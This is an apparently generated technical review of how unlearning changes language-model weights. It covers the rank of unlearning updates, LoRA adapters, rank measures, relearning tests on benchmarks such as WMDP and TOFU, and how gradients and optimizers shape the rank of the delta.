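# The rank of unlearning updates in language models, and forgetting through low-rank adapters

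## What unlearning does to a model's weights

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. In a large language model, this usually takes a short round of further training, which leaves the architecture unchanged but alters the weight matrices, the large tables of numbers that turn each layer's input into its output. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives a third matrix, the update. The update may spread over thousands of independent directions or lie almost entirely in a handful, and its rank is roughly the number of those directions. Rank affects how much space a developer needs to store the update and how easily someone else could remove it, and it may also affect how long the forgetting lasts.

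### Why developers unlearn, and on what data

Developers mostly use unlearning to comply with the law or prevent harm. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites models that repeat private details, reproduce copyrighted novels or could help someone build a biological weapon. The clean remedy would be to train a new model from scratch without the offending text. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls this exact unlearning and rules it out as too expensive. Deletion requests can also arrive at different times. In the paper's example, two people invoke the EU's data protection law 31 days apart. The developer has 30 days to satisfy each request, so it cannot wait and handle both at once.

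Developers instead use approximate methods, which need two sets of text. The forget set contains the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In the textbook version, the retain set is the rest of the training data, and the ideal result is a model indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge, using research papers and filtered documents from code repositories as forget sets. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better when the two sets differed in content. However, accuracy also fell sharply on general knowledge test questions about virology and computer security, which are closely related to the knowledge they were trying to remove. *Disentangling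 Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses Wikitext as its retain set. Training penalizes only weight changes that affect how the model processes the retain text, so the weights can move freely in directions that matter little for Wikipedia articles.

Three benchmarks recur in this literature. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. The developer fine-tunes a model on all of them, makes it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent, and compares the result with a model never trained on the forgotten ones. MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores six properties, including verbatim recall and how well a method handles repeated unlearning requests. WMDP uses four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues count 4,157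 questions, while *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) gives 3,668. A method succeeds on WMDP if accuracy drops towards the 25 per cent expected from guessing while scores on general tests hold.

### Three objectives

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses, which Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, write in the general form

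L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

where λ sets how heavily damage to the retain set counts. The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction error on retain text, or a penalty for drifting away from the original model's output probabilities. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** minimises

L_GA = E_f [ log π_θ(y|x) ]

where E_f is the average over the forget set and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to text y after prompt x. Training once lowered the prediction error on these texts, so gradient ascent runs the process backwards and raises it. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified logistic model, that the weights keep moving away from their starting point at a rate proportional to the number of steps. In their experiment on forgetting 1 per cent of TOFU, the forgetting was at its best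 after six gradient steps and then deteriorated drastically. They call this catastrophic collapse, and a collapsed model produces gibberish.

**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is their repair:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · E_f [ log σ( −β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ) ]

Here π_ref is the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a positive constant. The NPO gradient is the gradient ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight, 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the example becomes less probable than it was under the original model. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the weight is still 0.89 after the probability has fallen tenfold, and about 0.02 after it has fallen by a factor of 10²⁰. A fall that large is plausible because the probability of a whole answer is a product over all its tokens. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In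 the simplified model, the distance the weights move under NPO grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much of the difference between the two methods is how far the weights move.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, which Li and colleagues introduced, acts on the model's internal activations and leaves the output probabilities out of the forget loss altogether. In the notation of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, it minimises

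L_RMU = E_f [ Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ]

where h(t) is the activation vector at token t in a chosen layer, u is a random vector and c is a scale. The idea is to scramble what the model computes on hazardous text, so that the later layers have nothing useful to work with. A matching retain term penalises the squared distance between new and old activations on harmless text. With CUT, an early form of the method that steered towards the activations of a "novice" in place of a random vector, Li and colleagues found it enough to compute the loss at a single layer and update that layer and the two before it. Every other layer then stays exactly as it was. A claim about "the rank of the update" therefore has to specify which matrices it covers.

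None of these losses contains a term for the rank of the weight change, so the rank is a by-product of the data, the optimizer and the model.

### The weight delta and its singular directions

For any one weight matrix, write W₀ for the original and W_u for the version after unlearning. The weight delta is

ΔW = W_u − W₀

The unlearning update to a weight matrix is the unlearned matrix minus the original. It contains every change that unlearning made to that matrix, whatever the method, so subtracting it from the unlearned matrix restores the original.

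The standard tool for analyzing such a matrix is the singular value decomposition, ΔW = UΣVᵀ. It splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, each of which maps one input direction (a column of V) to one output direction (a column of U), scaled by a singular value (a diagonal entry of Σ). The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

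For example, let ΔW have the rows (4, 4) and (−1, 1). An input along (1, 1) comes out along (1, 0), stretched by 4√2, or about 5.66. An input along (−1, 1) comes out along (0, 1), stretched by √2, or about 1.41. The matrix is therefore the sum of two pieces, one with rows (4, 4) and (0, 0), the other with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 2, but the first piece contributes 32 of the 34 in the sum of its squared entries, about 94 per cent, so keeping only that piece gives a rank-1 matrix fairly close to the original.

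Real deltas resemble this example on a larger scale. They may have a few strong directions, followed by a long tail of weak ones that are almost never exactly zero, so researchers need softer measures of rank than a count of the nonzero ones. The example also shows that size, rank and direction are separate properties. Multiplying every entry by ten makes the change ten times larger but leaves its rank and directions the same. Swapping the two rows changes the output directions but not the rank or size. Dropping the weaker piece halves the rank but barely changes the size.

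### LoRA: a limit on rank by construction

A developer can also fix the maximum rank in advance. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original matrix and train two thin ones beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than both d and k. BA therefore has rank at most r, however long training runs. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. The constant α scales the change without changing its rank.

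Full fine-tuning can change all 16,777,216 entries of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size in models of seven or eight billion parameters. At r = 16, the two thin matrices have 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 entries in total, or 0.8 per cent as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that a developer must store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using r = 4 and adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix.

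"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" hypothesizes that the weight change a model needs to adapt to a task has a low "intrinsic rank", which would explain why training so few parameters is enough. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two sufficed where the full rank was 12,288. Those experiments taught models new tasks, so they don't show whether forgetting also needs only a low-rank change.

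### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

A model that answers poorly on the forget set may still hold the knowledge in its weights. Li and colleagues had some grounds for optimism about CUT. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations did little better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the method did more than mask the information. An automated search for adversarial prompts still drew only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, whereas it succeeded against the original model in under 50.

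Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a stricter standard. A method removes a fact only if the weights afterwards carry no information about it. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948: the unlearned weights should not be predictably different. Nobody can check this directly, so they use a relearning test:

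1. Take a set of facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and split it at random into a part T and a part V.
2. Unlearn all of it, T and V together.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T only.
4. Ask it about V.

The facts in T don't help a model guess those in V, so any knowledge of V that returns after retraining on T must have been in the weights all along. The score is the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. The division cancels out whatever the retraining teaches about the format of the questions.

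Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each tuned to lose at most 5 per cent of retain accuracy. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they turned up RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25 per cent, retraining still recovered most of the forgotten years. They also ran the test on the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, and most of the lost accuracy returned. RMU is a different method from CUT, so this does not directly overturn the earlier results, but it is a reason not to infer that knowledge has been removed when probes and prompts fail to find it.

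The one exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. Gradient ascent and wrong-answer training left a recovery rate below 35 per cent, close to what guessing would give on multiple-choice questions, but RMU's rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove, though they tried only one such dataset. TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so a good TOFU result may well overstate the same method's effect on knowledge from pretraining.

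Although high recovery shows that the method hid the facts, low recovery does not prove that it removed them. A method might hide each fact in a different place, and retraining on T would then not recover V. The "depth" of forgetting therefore means little unless one specifies which test it must withstand. Relearning is one such test. Another is quantization, which stores weights at lower numerical precision and can round away small changes.

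### Three open questions about the delta

The LoRA experiments show that a low-rank weight change can be enough for many tasks, but they don't show that full fine-tuning, which has no rank constraint, produces a low-rank change. They are even weaker evidence that it does so with an objective like gradient ascent.

It is unclear whether a low-rank constraint makes forgetting shallower. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adapters unlearned as well as full fine-tuning or better, but the relearning test gives reason to distrust good scores measured straight after unlearning. The two methods also tend to use different learning rates. Abitante and colleagues report that full fine-tuning for unlearning typically uses rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, while adapters tolerate about 10⁻⁴. An adapter's change is therefore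 likely to be larger as well as lower in rank, and an experiment that varies both at once cannot show which of them mattered.

Anyone with the original weights can find the change made by unlearning by subtracting them from the unlearned weights. Hu and colleagues list a similar operation as an advantage of LoRA, since a developer can recover the original matrix W₀ by subtracting the adapter's update, BA. Someone who has only the unlearned matrix faces a much harder problem, because they must distinguish the change from the effects of all other training. The change might be easier to detect if it is confined to a few strong directions than if it is spread thinly over thousands.

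## How the rank of a weight change is measured

Whether unlearning appears to change a weight matrix along a few directions or thousands depends partly on the measure of rank. The same weight change ΔW can be almost one-dimensional by one common measure and nearly full rank by another. All the usual measures use the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_n of ΔW, but they differ in how much the small ones count.

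### Four measures

The **exact rank** of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values. It suits a LoRA adapter but is nearly useless for the weight change of a fully fine-tuned matrix, because a tiny perturbation can change it (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*). Adding random noise in the eighth decimal place to a large rank-1 matrix will almost certainly raise its exact rank to the maximum. Software therefore counts only the singular values above some cutoff, so the result depends on the cutoff.

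The **90% rank** is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≥ 0.9 · Σ σ_i²

The sum on the right equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix, also known as its energy. The 90% rank is thus the number of directions needed to rebuild the matrix with at most a tenth of its energy missing. The 90% threshold is only a convention.

The **stable rank** compares the total energy with the energy of the strongest direction:

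sr(ΔW) = Σ σ_i² / σ₁²

The stable rank equals the exact rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal, and falls towards 1 as the largest grows relative to the rest. If each singular value is half the one before, the stable rank stays below 4/3 no matter how many there are.

The **effective rank** comes from signal processing, where engineers sometimes adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Exact rank moves in whole steps, so gradient methods cannot minimise it. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a version that takes any value between 1 and the exact rank:

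erank(ΔW) = exp( −Σ q_i log q_i ), where q_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

The q_i sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. Their entropy is higher when they are more evenly spread, and taking the exponential converts the entropy into a number of directions. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k.

### Two worked examples

For example, a matrix with singular values 8, 4, 1 and 1 has an exact rank of 4. The squared singular values are 64, 16, 1 and 1, for a total energy of 82. The strongest direction has 78% of this energy and the strongest two have 98%, so the 90% rank is 2. The stable rank is 82/64, or about 1.3. The effective rank uses each singular value's share of their sum, 14. These shares are 0.57, 0.29, 0.07 and 0.07. Their entropy is 1.055, so the effective rank is exp(1.055), or about 2.9.

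These four answers differ, though none is badly misleading. The differences can be much larger on a larger matrix. Suppose a 4096 × 4096 delta has one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 0.2. The strong direction has an energy of 100 and the weak ones together have 163.8, so the stable rank is 263.8/100, or about 2.6. Reaching 90 per cent of the energy requires the strong direction and 3,436 of the weak ones. The effective rank is about 3,950, or 96 per cent of the maximum.

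| Measure | 8, 4, 1, 1 | One value of 10, 4,095 values of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | 4 | 4,096 |
| 90% rank | 2 | 3,437 |
| Effective rank | 2.9 | 3,950 |
| Stable rank | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The effective rank is so high because its formula does not square the singular values. The strong direction has 38 per cent of the energy but only 10/829, or about 1.2 per cent, of the sum of the singular values. The entropy is therefore almost that of 4,096 equal directions.

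Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, places several measures in one family. Write p_i for direction i's share of the energy. Then

R_α = ( Σ p_i^α )^(1/(1−α))

counts the nonzero directions at α = 0 and approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. A higher α gives the strongest directions more weight, and R_α can never rise as α does. In the large example it falls from 4,096 at α = 0 to about 7 at α = 2 and 2.6 in the limit. The choice of α therefore goes a long way towards fixing the answer. Altaf ran into this with a real fine-tuning update, which was at 97 per cent of full rank by a count of singular values above 1 per cent of the largest, although its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of random noise.

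"Effective rank" has several meanings, so a claim that unlearning has "low effective rank" means little unless its author names the measure. Ipsen and Saibaba note that "effective rank" and "numerical rank" are also names for the stable rank. *Behemoth* (2026), which tests unlearning on synthetic data, uses "effective rank" for the rank that captures 95 per cent of the delta. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the exact rank in theory and for the number of clearly nonzero singular values in practice. The large example could therefore have an "effective rank" of 2.6, 3,767 (counting energy), 3,950 or 4,096. Even the last figure depends on the cutoff for "clearly nonzero". A cutoff at 1 per cent of the largest singular value keeps all 4,096 directions, while a cutoff at 10 per cent keeps one.

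### The truncation test

One can compute all four measures without ever running the model. To find out how many directions the forgetting needs, researchers can use a truncation test:

1. Decompose the delta of each changed matrix into its singular directions.
2. Keep the k strongest, which gives ΔW_k = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ.
3. Add ΔW_k to the original matrix W₀.
4. Compare the resulting model with the fully unlearned one on the forget set and the retain set.
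5. Repeat for other values of k.

By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to ΔW than ΔW_k. This holds for two common ways of measuring distance. The Frobenius norm is the square root of a matrix's energy, and the spectral norm is the most that the matrix can stretch an input of length one. What truncation leaves behind has the size

‖ΔW − ΔW_k‖_F = √( σ²_(k+1) + σ²_(k+2) + … )

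‖ΔW − ΔW_k‖₂ = σ_(k+1)

In the large example, keeping only the strongest direction discards 62 per cent of the energy. But the discarded part stretches any input by a factor of at most 0.2, compared with 10 for the kept direction. One could fairly describe this truncation either as losing most of the delta or as losing only its weakest parts.

Eckart–Young concerns the distance between matrices, and a model's behaviour also depends on the activations that a matrix receives. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, write the change in a layer's output as ΔW·a, where a is the incoming activation vector. In terms of the singular directions, this is

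ΔW·a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

so each direction contributes its singular value multiplied by the component of the activation along v_i. Suppose that, in the large example, the activations on hazardous text have a component of 0.5 along the strong direction and 50 along one of the weak ones. The strong direction then contributes 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the output, and the weak one contributes 0.2 × 50 = 10. Later layers complicate matters further, because they may amplify one output direction and barely respond to another.

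This is why the truncation test can disagree with all four measures. A delta with an effective rank in the thousands may still produce forgetting when truncated to a single direction, if the rest of the delta hardly affects the answers. Conversely, if forgetting depends on many small changes acting together, it may need hundreds of directions even when the delta's stable rank is 2.6. Zhong and Raghunathan claim that the strongest singular directions of a fine-tuning delta correspond to newly acquired behaviours, which is a reason to expect small values of k to work fairly often, though this claim is empirical and linear algebra does not guarantee it.

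The training data can have a large effect on a direction even when its singular value is small. Bai and colleagues analysed the gradient of the combined forget and retain losses. They proved that if a direction has a small singular value but carries a substantial signal from either loss, the forget and retain gradients must point in opposing directions there and largely cancel. Their result concerns a single gradient step, so it does not carry over directly to the finished delta, but it shows one way in which strong, opposing signals can produce a small singular value.

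Truncation also makes the delta smaller. If a model stops forgetting after truncation, the smaller size may be more responsible than the missing directions, so a fair control shrinks the whole delta evenly to the same size. Altaf ran such a control on a post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Halving the weaker directions, with the cutoff set by the stable rank, raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 0.6 points, within the margin of error. Shrinking the entire update evenly to the same size raised it by 3.4 points. This was not an unlearning update, but the effects of size and direction could be confused in the same way in unlearning.

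The result also depends on the test of forgetting. A truncated delta might keep accuracy on WMDP near chance and still do worse than the full delta under a relearning test. The value of k is how many directions one particular delta needs. A low-rank adapter might still work when k is high, because training under a rank limit may produce a different delta that needs fewer directions.

### Size, sparsity and intrinsic dimension

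None of the four measures depends on the size of the delta, so a paper that reports only a rank leaves out how much the weights changed. Even rank and size together do not determine what a change does. Altaf took the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into its instruction-following version, kept all its singular values and replaced its directions with random ones. The result had the same size as the real update and the same rank by every measure. Adding it to the base model cut accuracy on the mathematics problems from 59.5 to 5.8 per cent, whereas the real update raised it to 64.5 per cent.

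Sparsity, the share of entries that are exactly zero, is a different property from rank. A 4096 × 4096 identity matrix is more than 99.9 per cent zeros but has full rank, while a matrix of the same shape filled with ones has no zeros and rank 1. Unlearning methods can restrict either property. Bai and colleagues contrast their method, which drops the weak singular directions of each gradient, with the earlier SalUn, which blocks updates to entries with small gradients. Neither method guarantees a low-rank weight change. Training adds up many gradient steps, and even if every step had rank 1, 4,096 steps in different directions could produce a full-rank change.

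Intrinsic dimension is easier to confuse with rank, partly because it helped to inspire LoRA. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers a model needs to learn a task. They wrote all the model's parameters as

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, z is a list of d trainable numbers and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over every parameter. They trained only z, tried different values of d and looked for the smallest one that reached 90 per cent of the score of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. That figure comes from a variant that also learns a scale for each layer, and the plain version needed 322.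 Both are upper bounds, because a projection chosen with more care than a random one might need fewer.

Such a small number of parameters does not imply a low-rank change, because intrinsic dimension counts the free choices available in training, not the directions in which a matrix changes. Suppose d = 1, so that training adjusts a single number, which multiplies a fixed random pattern across all the weights. The part of the pattern that falls on a 4096 × 4096 matrix is itself a random matrix, which almost surely has full rank, so adjusting that one number can change the matrix in all 4,096 directions. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers but changes it in only one direction.

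Ipsen and Saibaba use "intrinsic dimension" in a different sense, for a property of a single matrix. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, it is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest. A weight delta ΔW is not usually symmetric, but ΔWᵀΔW is, and its intrinsic dimension equals the stable rank of ΔW.

### Traps in practice

Developers often store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.00006. This matters for unlearning because the learning rates that Abitante and colleagues report for full fine-tuning are below that threshold. With common optimizers, a single step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so if the developer also keeps the weights in bf16 during training, many steps may have no effect. In Altaf's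 first round of fine-tuning runs, which stored the weights this way, 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those runs and repeated the training with 32-bit weights.

Rounding can also raise the exact rank of a weight change. If a developer merges a rank-16 adapter into bf16 weights and someone later subtracts the original weights, the difference is the adapter's update BA plus rounding errors, and its exact rank may be in the thousands. The stable rank changes much less, because rounding errors mostly add tiny singular values.

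Altaf simulated the rounding errors and used their largest singular value as a limit for judging which directions could come from rounding alone. By Weyl's inequality, adding a noise matrix cannot raise any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the noise, so rounding alone cannot produce a direction above this limit. In one released update, from the preference-training stage of the language model OLMo 2 1B, only 13 per cent of the directions were above the limit, and 39 per cent of the entries were exactly zero. A simple count of directions would have put this update at 91 per cent of full rank.

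Comparing matrices of different shapes needs care too. An m × n matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about

mn / (√m + √n)²

which is 1,024 for a 4096 × 4096 matrix and about 455 for a 4096 × 1024 matrix. A stable rank of 400 is therefore well below noise in the square matrix but close to noise in the narrow one. Dividing by the maximum possible rank does not solve the problem, because the noise values become 0.25 and 0.44. Altaf's remedy is to report each measure beside its value for a random matrix of the same shape.

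A stable rank below the noise value is still weak evidence that an update is special, and it does not show that the right original model was subtracted. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B base model and the released model from its first post-training stage did not share a starting point, so subtracting one from the other did not give the update from that stage. Yet the difference had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than the noise value, almost the same as that of the genuine update, which Altaf obtained using a different base checkpoint.

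Measuring the unlearned matrix W_u instead of the delta hides a small change, because the original weights are so much larger. Across seven pairs of base and instruction-following models, Altaf found that neither the real update nor a random one of the same size changed the effective rank of the full weights by more than 0.5 per cent. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the effective rank of a model's output matrix did not reliably predict how well the model learned from fine-tuning or how much it forgot, though this was accidental forgetting during ordinary training rather than unlearning.

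Averaging stable rank over all layers can understate the rank of an update that changes only some of them. Li and colleagues' CUT, for example, updates three layers. If each changed matrix in a 32-layer model had a stable rank of 100, the average would be 100 over the changed matrices but about 9 over all layers, because the weight change in every other layer is a zero matrix, whose stable rank is zero by convention.

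Successive deletion requests raise a similar difficulty, because adding the stable ranks of the separate deltas does not bound the stable rank of the total change. For example, diagonal matrices with entries (10, 1, 1) and (−9, 0, 0) have stable ranks of 1.02 and 1, but their sum is the identity matrix, whose stable rank is 3. The exact rank of a sum is at most the sum of the exact ranks, so two rank-16 adapters together change a matrix by at most rank 32.

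## Whether full fine-tuning produces low-rank unlearning updates

Full fine-tuning puts no limit on the rank of the weight delta, so if an unlearning delta has low rank, the reason must lie in the gradients. A short derivation shows why gradients tend to have only a few strong directions, though the optimizer partly undoes this tendency. The most likely result is a delta with a few strong directions and many weak ones, which make it technically full rank. Researchers have measured this pattern after other kinds of fine-tuning, but there are hardly any direct measurements for unlearning.

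### Why gradients tend to have low rank

A weight matrix W in a linear layer receives an activation vector a_t for each token t and produces the output W·a_t. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, assigns to that output a vector g_t, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of the output changes. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is then

G = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ

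Each term is an outer product, a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank 1. A sum of T such terms has rank at most T, so the rank of the gradient cannot exceed the number of tokens in the batch. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) starts from the same decomposition to analyse how unlearning changes a model.

The number of tokens limits the gradient's rank when the forget set is small. Forgetting 1 per cent of TOFU means removing 40 question-answer pairs. If each pair has about 60 tokens, the forget set has about 2,400, so its gradient cannot have full rank in a 4096 × 4096 matrix. At 10 per cent there are about 24,000 tokens, and the limit no longer matters. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) uses a similar count for a method that computes its weight edit directly, without gradient steps. The method represents n forget samples by n columns, which span at most n directions and leave at least d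 − n of the d dimensions free for the edit.

The limit applies to the final delta only under narrow conditions. Every row of G is a combination of the activation vectors a_t. If those vectors never changed, the total change from plain gradient descent would stay in their span after any number of steps. The vectors do stay fixed for the first matrix that training changes, because everything before it is frozen or absent. Later matrices receive inputs that change with the earlier weights, so each step can add new directions. A retain set also contributes its own tokens, and a few thousand words of Wikipedia are enough to remove the limit.

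A more useful result concerns the sizes of the singular values. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix X and the output gradients as the rows of a matrix D, so that G = DᵀX. Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Train High, Ship Low*, use the standard inequality

σ_i(G) ≤ σ₁(D) · σ_i(X)

If the activations share a few strong directions, the singular values of X fall quickly, and those of G must stay below the same curve. Xiao and colleagues found that a few dominant components hold most of the variance of forget-set activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The inequality also holds with D and X exchanged, so similar output gradients have the same effect.

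However, this upper bound does not guarantee concentration. If every activation contains the same large vector m, its contribution to the gradient G is (Σ_t g_t)mᵀ. When the output gradients nearly cancel in the sum, the strongest activation direction almost disappears from G. Li, Ju and Voigt make no theoretical claim that gradients must concentrate, but they measured concentration while training rank-64 adapters on reasoning tasks. A budget equivalent to one direction per adapter matrix captured 13 per cent of the gradient's energy, and a budget of eight captured 66 per cent. These gradients included leftovers from earlier compression, which spread the energy out. For unlearning, Sondej and colleagues found that the 50 strongest directions of the forget-set gradient overlapped by 65 per cent with the 50 strongest directions of the activations. Much of the gradient's direction, though not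 all of it, therefore comes from the activations.

### What each unlearning loss contributes

The three losses change the output gradients g_t and leave the outer-product form alone.

With gradient ascent, a token that the model predicts with near certainty contributes little to the gradient at first. The derivative of log p with respect to the model's raw output scores is the correct token's indicator vector minus the predicted probabilities, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. On well-memorised text, the first gradients therefore come mostly from the minority of tokens that the model predicted with less certainty. As forgetting proceeds, the other tokens lose probability and start to contribute, so the gradient may span more directions later in training. NPO gives examples less weight as they become improbable, which gradually removes them from the gradient sum and does not raise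 the bound on its rank.

RMU gives the clearest case for low rank. Its loss is the sum of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens. For the last matrix that feeds into h, the gradient is

G = 2 Σ_t h(t) a_tᵀ − 2c · u (Σ_t a_t)ᵀ

The second term has rank exactly 1, because RMU pushes every token towards the same vector u. When c is large compared with the activations, this term dominates, so the first gradients should be close to rank 1. As h(t) approaches c·u, the two terms increasingly cancel, and the remainder can have any rank. This follows from the formula alone, and a measured delta could differ, especially because developers rarely apply the raw gradient.

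### How the optimizer raises the rank

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient G, so each step has the same rank as G. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running average of past gradients. If each gradient has rank at most k, the average after t steps can have rank up to tk. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) gives the same kind of bound, the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. Momentum can raise the rank of individual steps, but it does not change the bound on the total update, which is still a combination of the same gradients.

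Adam, and its common variant AdamW, are different because they rescale every entry separately. The step is

−η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m̂ is the running average of the gradients, v̂ is the running average of their squared entries, ε is a tiny constant, and the division works entry by entry. At the first step m̂ is the gradient and √v̂ is its absolute value, so only the sign of each entry survives. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, point out that AdamW reduces to the same sign rule for unlearning when one strips out its running averages and weight decay.

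Taking signs can raise the rank. Let x = (0, 1, 2) and y = (0.5, −0.5, −1.5), and let the gradient have the entries x_i + y_j. Its rows are

- (0.5, −0.5, −1.5)
- (1.5, 0.5, −0.5)
- (2.5, 1.5, 0.5)

Each row is the one above plus (1, 1, 1), so the third row is twice the second minus the first, and the rank is 2. The signs are

- (1, −1, −1)
- (1, 1, −1)
- (1, 1, 1)

Here the determinant is 4, so the rank is 3. The same construction works at any size, so a 4096 × 4096 gradient of rank 2 can produce a step of rank 4096.

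Whether this result counts against the low-rank hypothesis depends on how rank is measured. Taking signs multiplied the exact rank by about 2,000, but the stable rank rose only from 2 for the gradient to about 2.5 for the 4096 × 4096 sign matrix. The sign matrix's singular values have an exact formula and fall quickly, and four directions hold just over 90 per cent of its energy.

A gradient of rank exactly 1 with no zero entries keeps its rank under the sign rule, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs. Over several steps, though, v̂ also reflects earlier gradients, so its entries can differ in ways that the current gradient's do not. Li, Ju and Voigt proved that if m̂ has rank 1 and no zero entries, the Adam step has the same rank as the matrix 1/(√v̂ + ε), which almost always has full rank. Their proof is for the thin matrices of LoRA adapters, but the algebra behind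 the rank equality does not depend on the matrix's shape.

Li, Ju and Voigt also ran AdamW on a 1024 × 64 matrix with an artificial stream of random rank-1 gradients. By the third step, the update had reached the maximum rank of 64. Its best rank-1 approximation captured only 20 per cent of its energy at the tenth step and 26 per cent at the thirtieth, which correspond to stable ranks of about 5 and 4. A random matrix of that shape has a stable rank of about 41, so the update was still far from random. The experiment used no language model, and they had not yet run the matching measurement on real training.

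The analysis so far covers single steps, but the final delta is the sum of many steps, and directions that recur add up faster than directions that vary. Over 100 steps, a component that always points the same way grows to 100 times its single-step size, while one that points in a random direction each time grows to about 10 times. Long training on one narrow forget set could therefore bring back some of the concentration that Adam removes from each step. The size of this effect depends on how much the gradients agree over time, which theory alone does not determine.

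The answer also depends on the optimizer. Muon, one of the optimizers Choi and colleagues apply to unlearning, does not raise the rank of the momentum but pushes its nonzero singular values towards a common value. Each step is therefore spread about as evenly across singular directions as a matrix of its rank can be.

### Weight decay, the retain set and rounding

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which adds a small negative multiple of the pretrained matrix W to the delta. W nearly always has full rank, so the exact rank of the delta will usually be full too. The stable rank hardly changes, because the added term has very little energy. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a decay coefficient of 0.01 and 100 steps, decay shrinks the weights by about 0.001 per cent. A weight of 0.02 moves by 2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas 100 Adam steps in the same direction could move it by about 10⁻³.

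The retain loss has a larger effect. The gradient of the total loss is the forget gradient plus λ times the retain gradient, so its rank can be as high as the sum of the two. Retain text usually covers many subjects, so its gradient can add more directions. A penalty for moving away from the original model's activations or probabilities has zero gradient at the start, because nothing has moved yet, so the first step comes from the forget loss alone. Ordinary prediction error on retain text contributes from the first step.

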